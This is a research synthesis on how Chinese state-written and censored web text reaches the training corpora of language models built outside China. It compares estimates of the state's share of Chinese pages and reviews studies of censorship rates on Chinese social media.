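# Censored and state-written Chinese web text in the training data of language models built outside China

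## How does Chinese-language web text reach models built outside China, and what has the state done to it first?

Large language models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of documents, most of which come from the public web. Their developers work outside China and are not bound by Chinese content rules. But many of the Chinese-language pages in those collections come from China, where the ruling Communist Party writes some of the news, owns or supervises the outlets that publish it, and makes platforms delete posts. Researchers in political science and computer science have begun to ask how much of this text is used to train models built outside China, and whether it affects the models' answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics.

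*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), is the fullest attempt to answer this question. It describes government influence that reaches models through the web. Margaret Roberts, a co-author, stressed in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the findings are not evidence that AI companies want to please governments or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind.

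### From web page to model

A provincial Chinese newspaper might publish an 800-word article about a Party meeting on a web page that also contains a menu and advertisements. The page's route into a model usually begins with Common Crawl, a free public archive built by a program that automatically copies the web pages it can reach. By February 2024, according to Waight and colleagues, the archive held text from more than 250 billion pages, gathered over 17 years. Raw crawl data is full of menus, program code and gibberish, so developers have to clean it before training a model on it. Two open corpora, CulturaX and FineWeb-2, provide detailed examples of this cleaning.

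Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built *CulturaX* from two older extracts of Common Crawl, mC4 and OSCAR, which together held 13.5 billion documents. Software had already labelled each page with a language. The detector used for mC4 made many mistakes, so the team ran a better one and threw out every page on which the two disagreed. They then removed pages whose web addresses were on a blocklist that the University of Toulouse maintains for schools, which covers such things as pornography and hacking. Next, they scored every page on a dozen measures of quality, including its length, how often it repeats itself, and how badly a small statistical model trained on Wikipedia predicts its wording. They dropped any page that fell in roughly the worst tenth on any one measure. Finally, they removed near-copies and pages with repeated addresses.

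| Stage in CulturaX | Chinese documents left (millions) |
|---|---|
| mC4 and OSCAR merged | 444.37 |
| After the address blocklist | 444.03 |
| After the quality measures | 258.35 |
| After removal of near-copies | 222.37 |
| After removal of repeated addresses | 218.62 |

None of these steps depends on who wrote a page or who ordered it written. The blocklist removed fewer than one in a thousand Chinese pages. The newspaper article should pass easily because it is in clean standard Chinese and its edited prose is probably closer to Wikipedia's than a forum thread's is, though the team did not set out to test that.

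The treatment of copies matters more, because Chinese newspapers often reprint one another's text. Nguyen and colleagues broke each page into overlapping five-word sequences and treated two pages as copies if shared sequences made up at least 80% of all the distinct sequences in the pair. This method removes some reprints but misses others. If two newspapers print the same 800-word article and each surrounds it with 200 words of its own, the shared part is about 800 words out of 1,200, or 67%, and both pages stay in the corpus.

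*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer corpus that handles copies differently. The team processed 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, from summer 2013 to April 2024, into about 5 billion documents in more than a thousand languages. They kept one page from each cluster of near-copies, recorded the cluster's size, and later repeated some of the surviving pages up to ten times, a step they call rehydration. The number of repeats depends on how often the quality filter rejected pages from clusters of that size. Pages from cluster sizes with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times, and those from sizes with above-average rejection appear once. In French, the filter rejected pages that occurred only once or a huge number of times more often than those in between, and most of the other languages the team checked showed a similar pattern. An article that a modest number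 of sites reprint may therefore gain weight in the corpus, depending on which cluster sizes have low rejection rates in Chinese.

Penedo and colleagues chose their processing steps by training small models on the resulting text and testing them on skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge. For Chinese, the combined score rose from 20.3 after language identification to 24.3 at the end, and rehydration accounted for 1.8 points of that 4-point gain. They acknowledge that such tests do not measure bias or diversity. A pipeline tuned this way can improve a model's Chinese while leaving the political make-up of the text to chance.

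In the CulturaX dataset, Chinese supplies 3.60% of the tokens (the short pieces into which a model divides text) and English 45.13%. Developers can change such proportions before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the mixture. In post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions and behave as intended. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company said that most of the data for both stages was in English and that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English, from a US-centric point of view. If later models resemble GPT-4 in this respect, they learn Chinese from a fairly small amount of text, so the content of that text matters more.

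### What developers disclose

Developers outside China disclose very little about their training data. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not published the training data of the models under study and had described it only as "publicly available data". OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl, a web archive, and Meta used it for Llama, so later models were probably trained on it too. Google also crawls the web for its search engine and could train on those pages. More is known about Llama 2, whose pretraining data contained very few Chinese tokens, which later made it useful for experiments. In 2026, Waight and colleagues still described the exact composition of the training data for widely used commercial models as unknown.

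Researchers therefore study open corpora as stand-ins. Ahmed and colleagues searched Common Crawl for 326 web domains known to follow Chinese information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325 of them. This confirms that the archive contains such text but doesn't measure how much, since a single page is enough for a domain to count.

### What the state adds

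The state adds text most directly through scripted articles, which newspapers print on the orders of a central Chinese state body, using text that the body supplied. These articles look like ordinary news stories. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025) detected them by looking for nearly identical text printed in many newspapers on the same day, which seldom happens when editors choose their own stories.

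*Speaking with One Voice*, a research summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), describes a study of more than 11 million articles that 46 local Party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. The researchers looked for groups of closely similar articles that appeared on the same day in ten or more of the papers, a threshold that ordinary syndicated material, such as weather and football reports, rarely reaches. They then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives that the website China Digital Times has collected.

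This method relies heavily on the leaked directives, because same-day overlap alone cannot show whether papers were ordered to run the official version or their editors all thought it prudent. Leaks are never complete, so some uncertainty about individual articles remains. The threshold can also miss scripted articles, such as one that only five of the papers printed.

By this measure, scripted articles in Party newspapers rose from 6.1% of all articles in 2012 to 7.8% in 2022. Part of that rise may be because the papers were printing fewer articles overall. The rise on front pages, from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021, is much harder to explain this way. Papers also copied the scripts increasingly closely. Commercial papers carry somewhat less scripted text, though SCCEI gives two inconsistent ranges, a rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from 4% to 6%. The share jumps on politically sensitive days.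 Waight, Yuan and colleagues put the peak at 30% of articles in major newspapers, and SCCEI gives more than 50% for Party papers during the annual legislative sessions and the Party congresses held every five years.

Some of the scripts are not ideological. Scripts make up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy and 19.9% of those on national politics, but also 9.8% of those on law and crime and 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood. One script from May 2012 is a factual-sounding report on heavy rain and the disaster response. Scripts also appear outside newspapers. Between 2012 and 2019, they made up about a tenth of the headline articles on the homepage of Sina, a large commercial news portal.

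This work produced the reference collection that much of the later research on language models depends on. Waight and colleagues took 530,694 scripted articles from it and added 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying the political doctrine of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department, which directs propaganda and oversees the media. The app shows users approved material from official sources. The state picked or wrote the text in both sets, although scripting is covert and the app's purpose is public. The *Nature* paper calls the two sets together state-coordinated media.

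State media includes every outlet that a government owns or controls editorially, whether or not a given article follows a script. Most Chinese newspapers and magazines belong directly or indirectly to the central government, according to *Understanding the audience in framing research*, a study of how the Chinese press covers HIV. *Intermedia Agenda Setting amid the Pandemic* divides these official media into central, specialised and provincial or municipal outlets, and separates them from "semi-privatized" companies such as Sina, Sohu and Caixin.

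The state also supervises privately owned outlets. China keeps a list of approved news sources, and Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, reported that the list grew from 1,358 names to 1,459 in its 2025 edition, mostly through the addition of local government platforms. Guangdong province gained 59 government-affiliated outlets. The list dropped Caixin in 2021 and, in the 2025 edition, the magazine *Sanlian Life Weekly*, which had recently run investigative reports on flooding in Beijing and on arrests across regional borders.

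Supervised text is far more plentiful than scripted text, though the state controls each article less closely. Waight and colleagues collected 7,227,128 web articles published from 2012 to 2022 by Xinhua, the largest state news agency. That is about 1,800 a day, and more than thirteen times the number of scripted articles in their reference collection. A researcher who searches a corpus for state media in general can therefore find far more text than one who searches only for scripts.

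### What the state removes

Scripting and ownership add text to the web, while censorship removes other text or stops people from writing it. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "sanitized content" for the text that remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship under state rules. The two reports in *Sanlian Life Weekly* vanished from Chinese platforms after publication. Content on nonpolitical subjects can also disappear. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, describes a video about a faulty brake pedal in an electric car that became the top search term within hours and had disappeared within 24 hours.

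A crawler can copy a page only before censors remove it, but the archive then keeps the text even after the page is gone. Text that people withhold through self-censorship is never published, so crawlers cannot collect it at all.

The state often combines adding text with removing it. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak, according to SCCEI, 708 Chinese newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, and nearly all of those articles followed a script. After Wuhan was locked down on January 23, 2020, the papers published between 10,000 and 15,000 a day. Until shortly before the lockdown, a reader or crawler looking for Chinese press coverage of the disease would have found little besides the government's version.

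Researchers studying a training corpus need different methods to find state-written scripts and to identify what was deleted. With a copy of a script, they can search for its wording and count the matches. A deleted post leaves nothing to match, so they have to infer its absence from other evidence, such as records of deletion or the slant of the surviving text.

### Why state text is easy to collect

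State-owned news organisations often leave their articles free to read. Waight and colleagues suggest that one reason is that these organisations have not faced the financial pressure that badly weakened newspapers in democracies. Independent publishers have increasingly put their work behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* has gone to court to keep AI companies from using its work. The amount that state media publish also helps their text reach training data. *The softening of Chinese digital propaganda*, a study of the *People's Daily* account on the platform Weibo, describes official media as producing a massive amount of content to stay visible.

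Other sites then repeat the state-written text. *From platform carnival to official discourse* cites research on more than a thousand Chinese news portals, which found that a story from a small site could spread across the whole network once the major portals reposted it. Brandon Stewart, another author of the *Nature* paper, told UC San Diego that state phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment. A developer who blocked every government web address would still collect a good deal of state-written text.

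Much everyday Chinese writing is harder to reach because people post it on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, where a crawler without an account gets only what the platform opens to visitors. There is only indirect evidence that this reduces the amount of Chinese in web corpora. Chinese supplies fewer tokens to CulturaX than German (5.66%) or French (5.06%), although it has far more speakers than those two languages together. Nguyen and colleagues' cleaning of the corpus does not explain this, since it lowered the Chinese share of documents only from 3.3% to 3.0%. Apps and login walls could explain the small share, but so could earlier filtering in mC4 and OSCAR or a crawler's poor access to servers in China.

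### Two scripts, and a different set of rules

Mainland China writes Chinese in Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones. The name Taiwan, for example, is 台湾 in Simplified and 台灣 in Traditional. Grammar and meaning stay the same, but computers store 湾 and 灣 under different codes, so a model receives different input. Ahmed and colleagues use the scripts as a rough guide to where text comes from, because most people who write in Simplified characters live under mainland censorship and most who write in Traditional characters do not. The guide is imperfect because Singapore also uses Simplified characters and software can easily convert a page from one script to the other.

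The Chinese state directly regulates models made in China. Before a developer may offer a model to the public there, the model must pass official testing for adherence to "core socialist values", and it must not incite subversion of state power. Ahmed and colleagues note that Baidu's Ernie, DeepSeek and Doubao refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and other forbidden subjects. ChatGPT and Gemini have not gone through that approval, and China's national firewall blocks them, so any influence the Chinese state has on their answers must come through their training text.

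## How much of the Chinese text in open training corpora comes from the state?

Estimates of the state's share of Chinese training text run from 0.2% to 7.64% of pages. Researchers either search a corpus for wording they already know comes from the state or count the pages from particular websites. The two methods pick out largely different pages, which explains much of the spread.

### Searching for the state's wording

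In the first of their six studies, which they ran in March and April 2024, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for wording from the state-coordinated media described earlier. After cleaning the media collection and removing duplicates, they had 423,134 scripted articles and 198,693 articles from the study app Xuexi Qiangguo. They compared these with 189,486,611 CulturaX documents, about 29 million fewer than Nguyen and colleagues counted in the finished corpus, perhaps because Waight's team used only pages in Simplified characters.

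Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first divided each text into words. The team then listed every run of five consecutive words, including overlapping ones. Two people who write independently about the same meeting will share many single words and word pairs but seldom many runs of five, so many shared runs suggest copying.

The measure of overlap was cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of counts, one for every five-word sequence. If no sequence occurs twice within a text, the formula comes down to this:

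similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the page × sequences in the state article)

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a page counted as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any article in the reference collection. For example, if a web page has 1,000 distinct sequences, a script has 400, and they share 130, the score is 130 ÷ √(1,000 × 400), or about 0.21. The page is a match, though only 13% of its sequences appear in the script. The team chose this low threshold because pages in CulturaX often contain advertisements and other material besides the main article.

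The score also depends on the lengths of the two texts. A page that contains a whole script matches only if it is at most 25 times as long as the script. A page of 100 sequences matches a 400-sequence script if they share 40 sequences, since 40 ÷ √(100 × 400) is exactly 0.2. A 44-word passage contains 40 sequences. Such a passage is about two sentences long, since the median sentence in a sample of scripted articles had 22 words. The same passage on the 1,000-sequence page would score 0.06, and the page would not count. The method therefore misses brief quotations on long pages and most paraphrase.

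### How reliable the matches are

Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading pairs of texts, each a CulturaX page and a scripted article that shared some wording. The team drew the pairs at random from several bands of similarity. For each pair, the assistants judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both found higher rates in the higher bands. They agreed on 88.2% of all labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement.

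False matches are a small problem. The study's overall match rate was 1.64%, and the corrected rate would still be 1.40% even if every match fell in the lowest band and the stricter assistant was always right.

Authorship is harder to establish than copying, and the assistants judged only copying. A web page and a script may both quote a law, a leader's speech or an earlier news report. The original will often be official too, but a match doesn't prove that it is. The reference collection also has errors, because it relies on an earlier study's predictions of which articles were scripted. The assistants read no pairs from Xuexi Qiangguo, but the team expected similar results there because those texts are also news articles.

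The assistants also judged whether the two texts in each pair had the same main subject. In every band, their most common answer was that at least one text had no central focus, usually because the CulturaX page was made up of separate items. They agreed less often on this question, in 75% of cases (kappa = 0.55). Still, the labels and the scores both indicate that most matching pages contain a stretch of official wording among other material and are not reprints.

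The match rate is a share of pages, and the state's share of the words may be quite different. If official wording filled a third of each matching page, and those pages were of average length, it would make up about 0.5% of the Chinese text. The share would be higher if matching pages were much longer than average. A model learns from words, so the lack of a measured word share is a gap in the evidence.

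### What the search found

Waight and colleagues matched more than 3.1 million documents, or roughly one Chinese page in 61. The rate was much higher for pages that contained certain keywords for China's leaders and political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Some keywords select pages more narrowly than others. The name Xi Jinping was enough to put a page in one group. The economy group, which the team placed among the institutions, took any page with the word for "economy" and either "society" or "development". The highest rate, 23.98%, came from pages that contained the words for Communist Party, Central Committee and plenary session, a formal meeting of the Party's leadership. Such a page is quite likely to be an official announcement or to quote one, so the choice of keywords explains some of that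 rate. Still, nearly a quarter of the pages from which a model could learn about these meetings share long stretches of wording with state-coordinated media.

The proportion of matching pages also varies among the five Common Crawl extracts in CulturaX, which are mC4 and four versions of OSCAR. The team's project page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, gives mC4 the highest rate, 2.1%. The rate in the raw crawl may well be higher, because the makers of CulturaX had removed many near-identical reprints.

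Another reason Waight and colleagues think their rates are too low is that their two collections capture only some of the state's direct intervention in the media and almost none of its indirect effects. For example, an official press release that never became a newspaper script would produce no match unless its wording also appeared in one of the collections.

### Where the matching pages come from

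The team next looked at the web addresses of the matching pages. They took a 2019 list of digital media from WiseNews, a commercial news database, and kept 3,383 news websites from mainland China. They then added every address containing "gov.cn", the ending that Chinese government sites use. Two of the five extracts had missing or faulty addresses, so the counts cover 141.1 million documents, about three-quarters of the total.

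These known government and news sites supplied 12.2% of the matching pages, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese pages in CulturaX. Most matching pages came from other sites, even among those with political keywords.

A news site that belongs to the Party's Beijing committee has the most matching pages, with 4,059, followed by Xinhua with 3,333 and the central government's website with 2,167. The *People's Daily* and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences are also in the top ten, but so are a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together, the ten sites account for about 21,400 pages, less than 1% of all the matches, so state wording is spread thinly over a great many websites.

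Waight and colleagues infer that state wording reaches the corpus by two main routes, one of which is direct crawling. Common Crawl copies the sites of newspapers that have to carry government scripts, including the scripts themselves. Each month its crawler tries to fetch a roughly random selection of pages from a large database of known addresses, so a news organisation with many free pages has many chances of being included.

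The other route, which the researchers think is more common, is the spread of standard official wording across the Chinese internet. The Party has fixed expressions for its doctrines, and officials, companies and websites repeat them without being specifically ordered to. A page has to contain long official passages, or a great many of these expressions, to count as a match. The slogan "Guided by Xi Jinping's Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" is about ten words in Chinese and yields about six sequences, while the page and the script in the earlier example needed to share 127.

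The addresses give only partial support for this second route. Government and news sites missing from the list count as "elsewhere", and the team says its 12.2% is probably too low. Searching whole addresses can also overcount, because one site's address sometimes contains another's name. More importantly, a company website might match because it reposted a complete news article or because its staff wrote a notice in official language. Both spread state wording, but only the first begins with a particular article, and the published figures do not separate them. The team also mentions a third possibility, that news outlets outside China quote scripted articles directly, but does not estimate how often this happens.

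### A wider net: Xinhua and state television

As a check, the team repeated the search with the 7.2 million Xinhua articles and 89,793 transcripts from Xinwen Lianbo, the nightly news programme of the state broadcaster CCTV. The transcripts ran from 2016 to June 2025. To save computing time, the team compared these articles and transcripts with a random 5% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or about 9.5 million pages.

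Matches were again more common on sensitive political subjects, but the rates were consistently higher than for scripted articles or Xuexi Qiangguo, including for football and the weather. The team attributes this to Xinhua and CCTV reporting plenty of news that the state has no particular interest in controlling. Size probably contributes too, since the collection is almost twelve times as large as the original one and each additional article gives a page another chance to match.

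### The comparison with Wikipedia

Waight and colleagues use two comparisons with Wikipedia to put the 1.64% rate in proportion, and the better-known comparison is the weaker one.

In that comparison, there are about 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own web domain, which make up 0.0402% of the corpus. The matching pages are identified by their wording and the Wikipedia pages by their web address, so a blog that copies three paragraphs from a state newspaper adds to the state's total, but copying as much from Wikipedia would not add to Wikipedia's.

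Deduplication may distort the figure further. Many sites copy Wikipedia articles, and deduplication removed some near-identical pages from CulturaX. The surviving copy was not necessarily the one on Wikipedia's site, so the count for Wikipedia's domain can fall while the text stays in the corpus.

To compare the reach of state-coordinated media and Wikipedia more fairly, the team searched CulturaX for the wording of 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, using the same threshold of 0.2. They excluded short articles and those not in Simplified characters. The two reference collections were now similar in size, and 0.13% of CulturaX pages matched a Wikipedia article, more than three times Wikipedia's share by domain. The match rate for state-coordinated media was about 12 times Wikipedia's match rate.

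Pages from gov.cn or chinacourt.org, a site for China's courts, make up 1.65% of the corpus, which is also about 41 times Wikipedia's 0.0402%. This comparison is consistent because both shares are counted by web address, though deduplication may still lower Wikipedia's count. It is weak evidence of how much scripted news the corpus contains, because government websites have many other kinds of page.

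Baidu is the search company that hosts China's closest equivalents to Wikipedia and Yahoo Answers. Matching pages outnumber pages from Baidu's sites by about 16 to 1, so Baidu's share is roughly 0.1%, not much larger than Wikipedia's.

### Counting pages by outlet

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines how much state media from around the world appears in training corpora, with China as one of its cases. It counts websites instead of searching for wording. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, all from existing training corpora.

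The team started with State Media Monitor, a database that classifies state and public media companies by funding, ownership and editorial control. They combined its seven categories into "controlled" outlets, which include Xinhua and Russia's RT, and "independent" ones, which include public broadcasters such as the BBC. The database lists companies and their newspapers or channels but doesn't consistently list web addresses, so the team asked a language model to suggest them. People then checked every suggestion and searched for replacements for the wrong ones. This produced 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets in 173 countries. The team extracted every page from these sites that appears in FineWeb-2 or its English counterpart, FineWeb, then dropped countries and languages with very few pages.

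FineWeb-2 has 636 million pages in Mandarin Chinese, and by this count 0.2% of them come from state media. The same method gives 1.0% for Russian and 3.4% for Turkish. The shares are higher for Tibetan (4.4%) and Uyghur (17.8%), two minority languages in China with far less text online. Li and colleagues attribute the low Chinese figure to the large number of other Chinese web pages.

The 0.2% includes any listed outlet that publishes in Chinese, whichever government is behind it, so it overstates the share from China's own state media. China's outlets have only 419,000 non-English pages in the dataset. Even if all of them were in Mandarin, they would make up less than 0.07% of the Mandarin pages. The rest of the 0.2%, more than half of it, must come from outlets in other places, such as Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which the dataset counts separately from China.

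Outlets labelled "controlled" supply 74.8% of the state media pages in Mandarin, but the label also covers state media from outside China. It includes Singapore's state media and the US government's Voice of America, which was added because State Media Monitor reclassified its parent agency in 2025. A Chinese-language Voice of America report criticising the Communist Party would count as controlled state media.

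The count is almost certainly far too low for China. The table has 1,183 addresses for the whole world, while Waight and colleagues found 3,383 news websites in mainland China alone, so most local Party newspapers cannot be in it. Government websites are absent because they are not media outlets, and a scripted article on an unlisted site goes uncounted. The count may also miss Xinhua's Chinese pages, because the team's published sample entries give the English section of Xinhua's website as its address. The team writes that it matched domains, which would include the Chinese pages, but if the program required the full address, it would have missed them.

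Li and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They used current web addresses, so an outlet that has changed its address may be missing from older crawls. They also suggest that a share of news pages would be more informative than a share of all pages, since most of the web consists of shops, forums and similar sites, but they did not calculate it.

### Whether the sites are there at all

Ahmed and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether state-linked domains appear in Common Crawl at all, and found 325 of the 326 on their list. The list comes from Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023), which studied search engines that operate in China. That report describes "soft" censorship, in which a search for a sensitive subject returns results only from authorised sources. On web search engines, these are generally government websites and state-aligned media.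 The domains are therefore closely tied to what a person in China is allowed to find on a sensitive subject.

The near-perfect score shows that the sites do not, as a group, block Common Crawl, and that its crawler can reach servers in China. Blocking or unreachable servers could have kept state text out of training data altogether. But the search covered the raw archive, and the makers of corpora like CulturaX and FineWeb-2 remove most of its pages. Common Crawl is also so large that it would be surprising if many well-known domains were missing.

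### Why the estimates differ

| Result | Corpus | What it counts | What it misses or wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64% of pages | CulturaX | Pages that share substantial wording with scripted or Xuexi Qiangguo articles | Misses short quotations, paraphrase and most other state text |
| 1.65% of pages | CulturaX | Pages from gov.cn or chinacourt.org | Misses state media and reposts |
| 7.64% of pages | CulturaX | Pages from known government or mainland news sites | Includes commercial news; misses unlisted sites and reposts |
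| 0.2% of pages | FineWeb-2 | Pages from listed state and public media of any country | Includes foreign outlets; misses government sites, most local papers and reposts |
| 325 of 326 domains | Common Crawl | State-linked sites with at least one page | Gives no quantity |

The first two results, 1.64% and 1.65%, are almost identical by coincidence. They describe mostly separate sets of pages, because government sites account for at most 12.2% of the pages with matching wording. That share is an upper limit because it also includes news sites.

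The same arithmetic shows that a page's origin reveals little about its wording. If the overall match rate also holds for the pages with usable addresses, about 2.6% of the pages on known government and news sites match, compared with about 1.6% of pages elsewhere. The rate on government and news sites is low because scripts make up only a small part even of Party newspapers, and because the list of sites includes commercial news portals with their sports and financial pages.

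Roughly 9% of Chinese CulturaX either comes from a known government or news site (7.64%) or appears on another site and shares substantial wording with state-coordinated media. Not all of this is state text, since it includes pages such as a commercial portal's football report. The 9% figure may be a reasonable starting point for readers interested in which institutions supply a model's Chinese news, but 1.64% is the better one for those interested in central propaganda directives.

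The 0.2% figure for FineWeb-2 is lower mainly because it is based on a very short list of outlets, so it does not show that FineWeb-2 has a smaller share of state text than CulturaX. The true shares may well differ, since the two corpora filter text and handle duplicates differently, but comparing them would require running the same text search on both.

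## How much of the text has passed through censorship?

A corpus contains only text that survived censorship, so the share that censors affected is harder to measure than the share the state wrote. Waight and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Ahmed and colleagues looked for state-linked text in corpora or web archives, but none estimated how much of the text censorship had affected.

It is unclear whether such an estimate should count the text that passed through censorship, the text that censors removed, or the text that censorship changed. Suppose the users of a mainland forum write 100 posts, moderators delete 13, and a crawler copies the other 87. All 87 are sanitized text, since they survived under the state's rules, but nobody could work out from them that 13% of the posts are missing. Most of the 87 may also be recipes or football talk that their writers would have written the same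 way without censors. A corpus could therefore consist mainly of sanitized text that censorship had barely changed, and still be missing nearly everything people wrote about a particular protest.

### Script and web address

The share of pages in Simplified characters, the mainland's script, is the easiest proxy for the share that has passed through censorship. Waight and colleagues did not search roughly 29 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, which may be the ones in Traditional characters. If so, about 87% of CulturaX's Chinese pages are in Simplified characters.

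That probably overestimates how much text is sanitized. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that large diaspora communities use both scripts, in countries that censor the internet heavily and in countries that do not. Going by script can also miss official text, for example from Macao, where traditional characters are standard. In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, an early sketch of Ahmed and colleagues' study, Ahmed and Knockel found all of the 326 domains in Common Crawl except the Macao government's website.

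Some Simplified text also looks like material that censors would have removed. Kazemi and colleagues cite press reports that terms from spam, pornography and gambling were common among the longest and shortest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A string of characters usually gets its own token because it is common in a sample of text, so the sample probably included many such pages. Other prominent tokens were "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China", which they take as a sign that much of the training data came from state-controlled media. This is weak evidence, because the frequency of a phrase doesn't show how much of the text came from state media, and the country's official name appears in all kinds of legal and commercial writing.

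Web addresses are better evidence of the rules under which a page was published. Known government and mainland news sites supply 7.64% of the Chinese pages in CulturaX, but that figure leaves out mainland shops, forums and company sites, which have to follow the rules too. A fuller count could use the location of each site's server, but it would misclassify mainland companies with servers abroad and mainland articles that foreign sites have copied. Crawlers also collect little from apps such as WeChat and Douyin, so a low mainland share could simply mean that they miss a lot of censored conversation.

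Even a perfect count of web addresses would not show what is missing. According to Yang and Roberts's *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), editors at Baidu Baike, the mainland's main alternative to Wikipedia, must register under their real names. Reviewers check every edit before it appears, and pages on national leaders and other sensitive subjects may cite only government media. Baike has no pages on the June 4th Incident of 1989 or the activist Chen Guangcheng, though Chinese Wikipedia has both. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", the site automatically returned an error. They could not tell how many of Baike's missing pages are due to censorship, because that would require an internal list.

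### Deletion rates on social media

Researchers can observe censorship more directly on social media, because they can save posts as they appear and check later which have gone. Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2012), in *Censorship and deletion practices in Chinese social media*, did this on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. They gathered 56 million messages and checked 1.3 million of them, of which just over 16% had disappeared. Messages were more likely to disappear if they contained certain political terms or came from Tibet or Qinghai. Because people also delete their own posts, the 16% figure doesn't measure censorship alone.

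Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, used Weibo's error messages to distinguish censors' deletions from users' own. Some missing posts returned "permission denied", which users apparently cannot trigger themselves. Others returned "post does not exist", which appeared when users deleted their own posts but also after some censorship. The team checked the posts of about 3,500 users who often wrote on sensitive subjects, once a minute per user for seven weeks in 2012. Of all these users' posts, 12.8% disappeared, including the 4.5% that returned "permission denied". The censorship rate for this group is probably between those two figures.

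For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected 3.7 million blog and forum posts on 85 topics from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, and analyzed a random sample of 127,283 more closely. Censors had removed about 13% of posts overall. The researchers had rated the topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but the ratings predicted censorship poorly. Censors removed 24% of posts on highly sensitive topics, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, 17% on medium ones, such as the one-child policy, and 16% on low ones, such as a popular video game.

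Censorship depended much more on the event being discussed than on the general topic. King and colleagues identified 87 bursts of posting and compared the share of posts censored during each burst with the share on the same topic at other times, which was typically 3% to 5%. When a burst concerned protests or other collective action, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in bursts about government policy and by 4 points in bursts about other news. Censors also removed posts about a false rumour that the iodine in salt protects against radiation, apparently because it had set off a rush to buy salt. A corpus built from these sites in 2011 would have kept plenty of criticism of officials but lost many accounts of protests.

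Later studies found lower rates. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, followed 17 sensitive search terms on Weibo for four months in 2018 and found that the platform had removed 2.28% of the posts. On WeChat, a University of Hong Kong project called WeChatscope tracked more than 4,000 public accounts that covered daily news. The South China Morning Post reported that about 11,000 of the accounts' 1.04 million articles in 2018, roughly 1.1%, had been censored. The team explained in Global Voices' *Censored on WeChat* (2019) that its program treated an article as censored once it disappeared. According to Time, the most common official reason was that the publisher had deleted the article. That could reflect an order, caution or an ordinary change of mind. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) had also found less censorship on WeChat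 than other researchers had found elsewhere on Chinese social media, but warned that its posts were not a random sample.

| Study | Posts examined | Share removed | Who removed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamman and colleagues | 1.3 million Weibo messages | 16% | Platform or user |
| King and colleagues | 127,283 blog and forum posts, 2011 | 13% | Censors |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2.38 million Weibo posts by sensitive users, 2012 | 4.5% to 12.8% | Platform only (4.5%); platform or user (12.8%) |
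| Ng and colleagues | About 41,000 Weibo posts with sensitive terms, 2018 | 2.28% | Platform |
| South China Morning Post, on WeChatscope | 1.04 million WeChat articles, 2018 | 1.1% | Platform or publisher |

### Why these rates do not apply to a web corpus

The rates depend heavily on whose posts the researchers followed. On July 20, 2012, Zhu and colleagues were following about 3,500 users and recorded 1,056 posts that Weibo itself had removed. On the same day WeiboScope, another University of Hong Kong project, was following about 300,000 users with large audiences and recorded only 54. WeiboScope checked less often, which may explain part of the gap, but people who write about politics clearly lose far more posts than most.

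A web corpus is a different kind of sample, made up of whole pages, few of them from Weibo or WeChat. Its makers have also already removed many short and repeated texts. In the data that Zhu and colleagues collected, 82% of deleted posts were reposts, so thousands of deletions may represent far fewer distinct texts. When a news site's editor follows instructions to drop a story, there is no deletion to count.

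Weibo made about 90% of its own deletions within a day of posting, and nearly 30% within half an hour. A crawler that visits every few weeks will seldom capture a post before it is deleted, so a corpus lacks nearly everything that censors deleted, whether that was 1% of posts or 16%. The latest of these measurements date from 2018, while the crawls in FineWeb-2 run to April 2024.

### What people never publish

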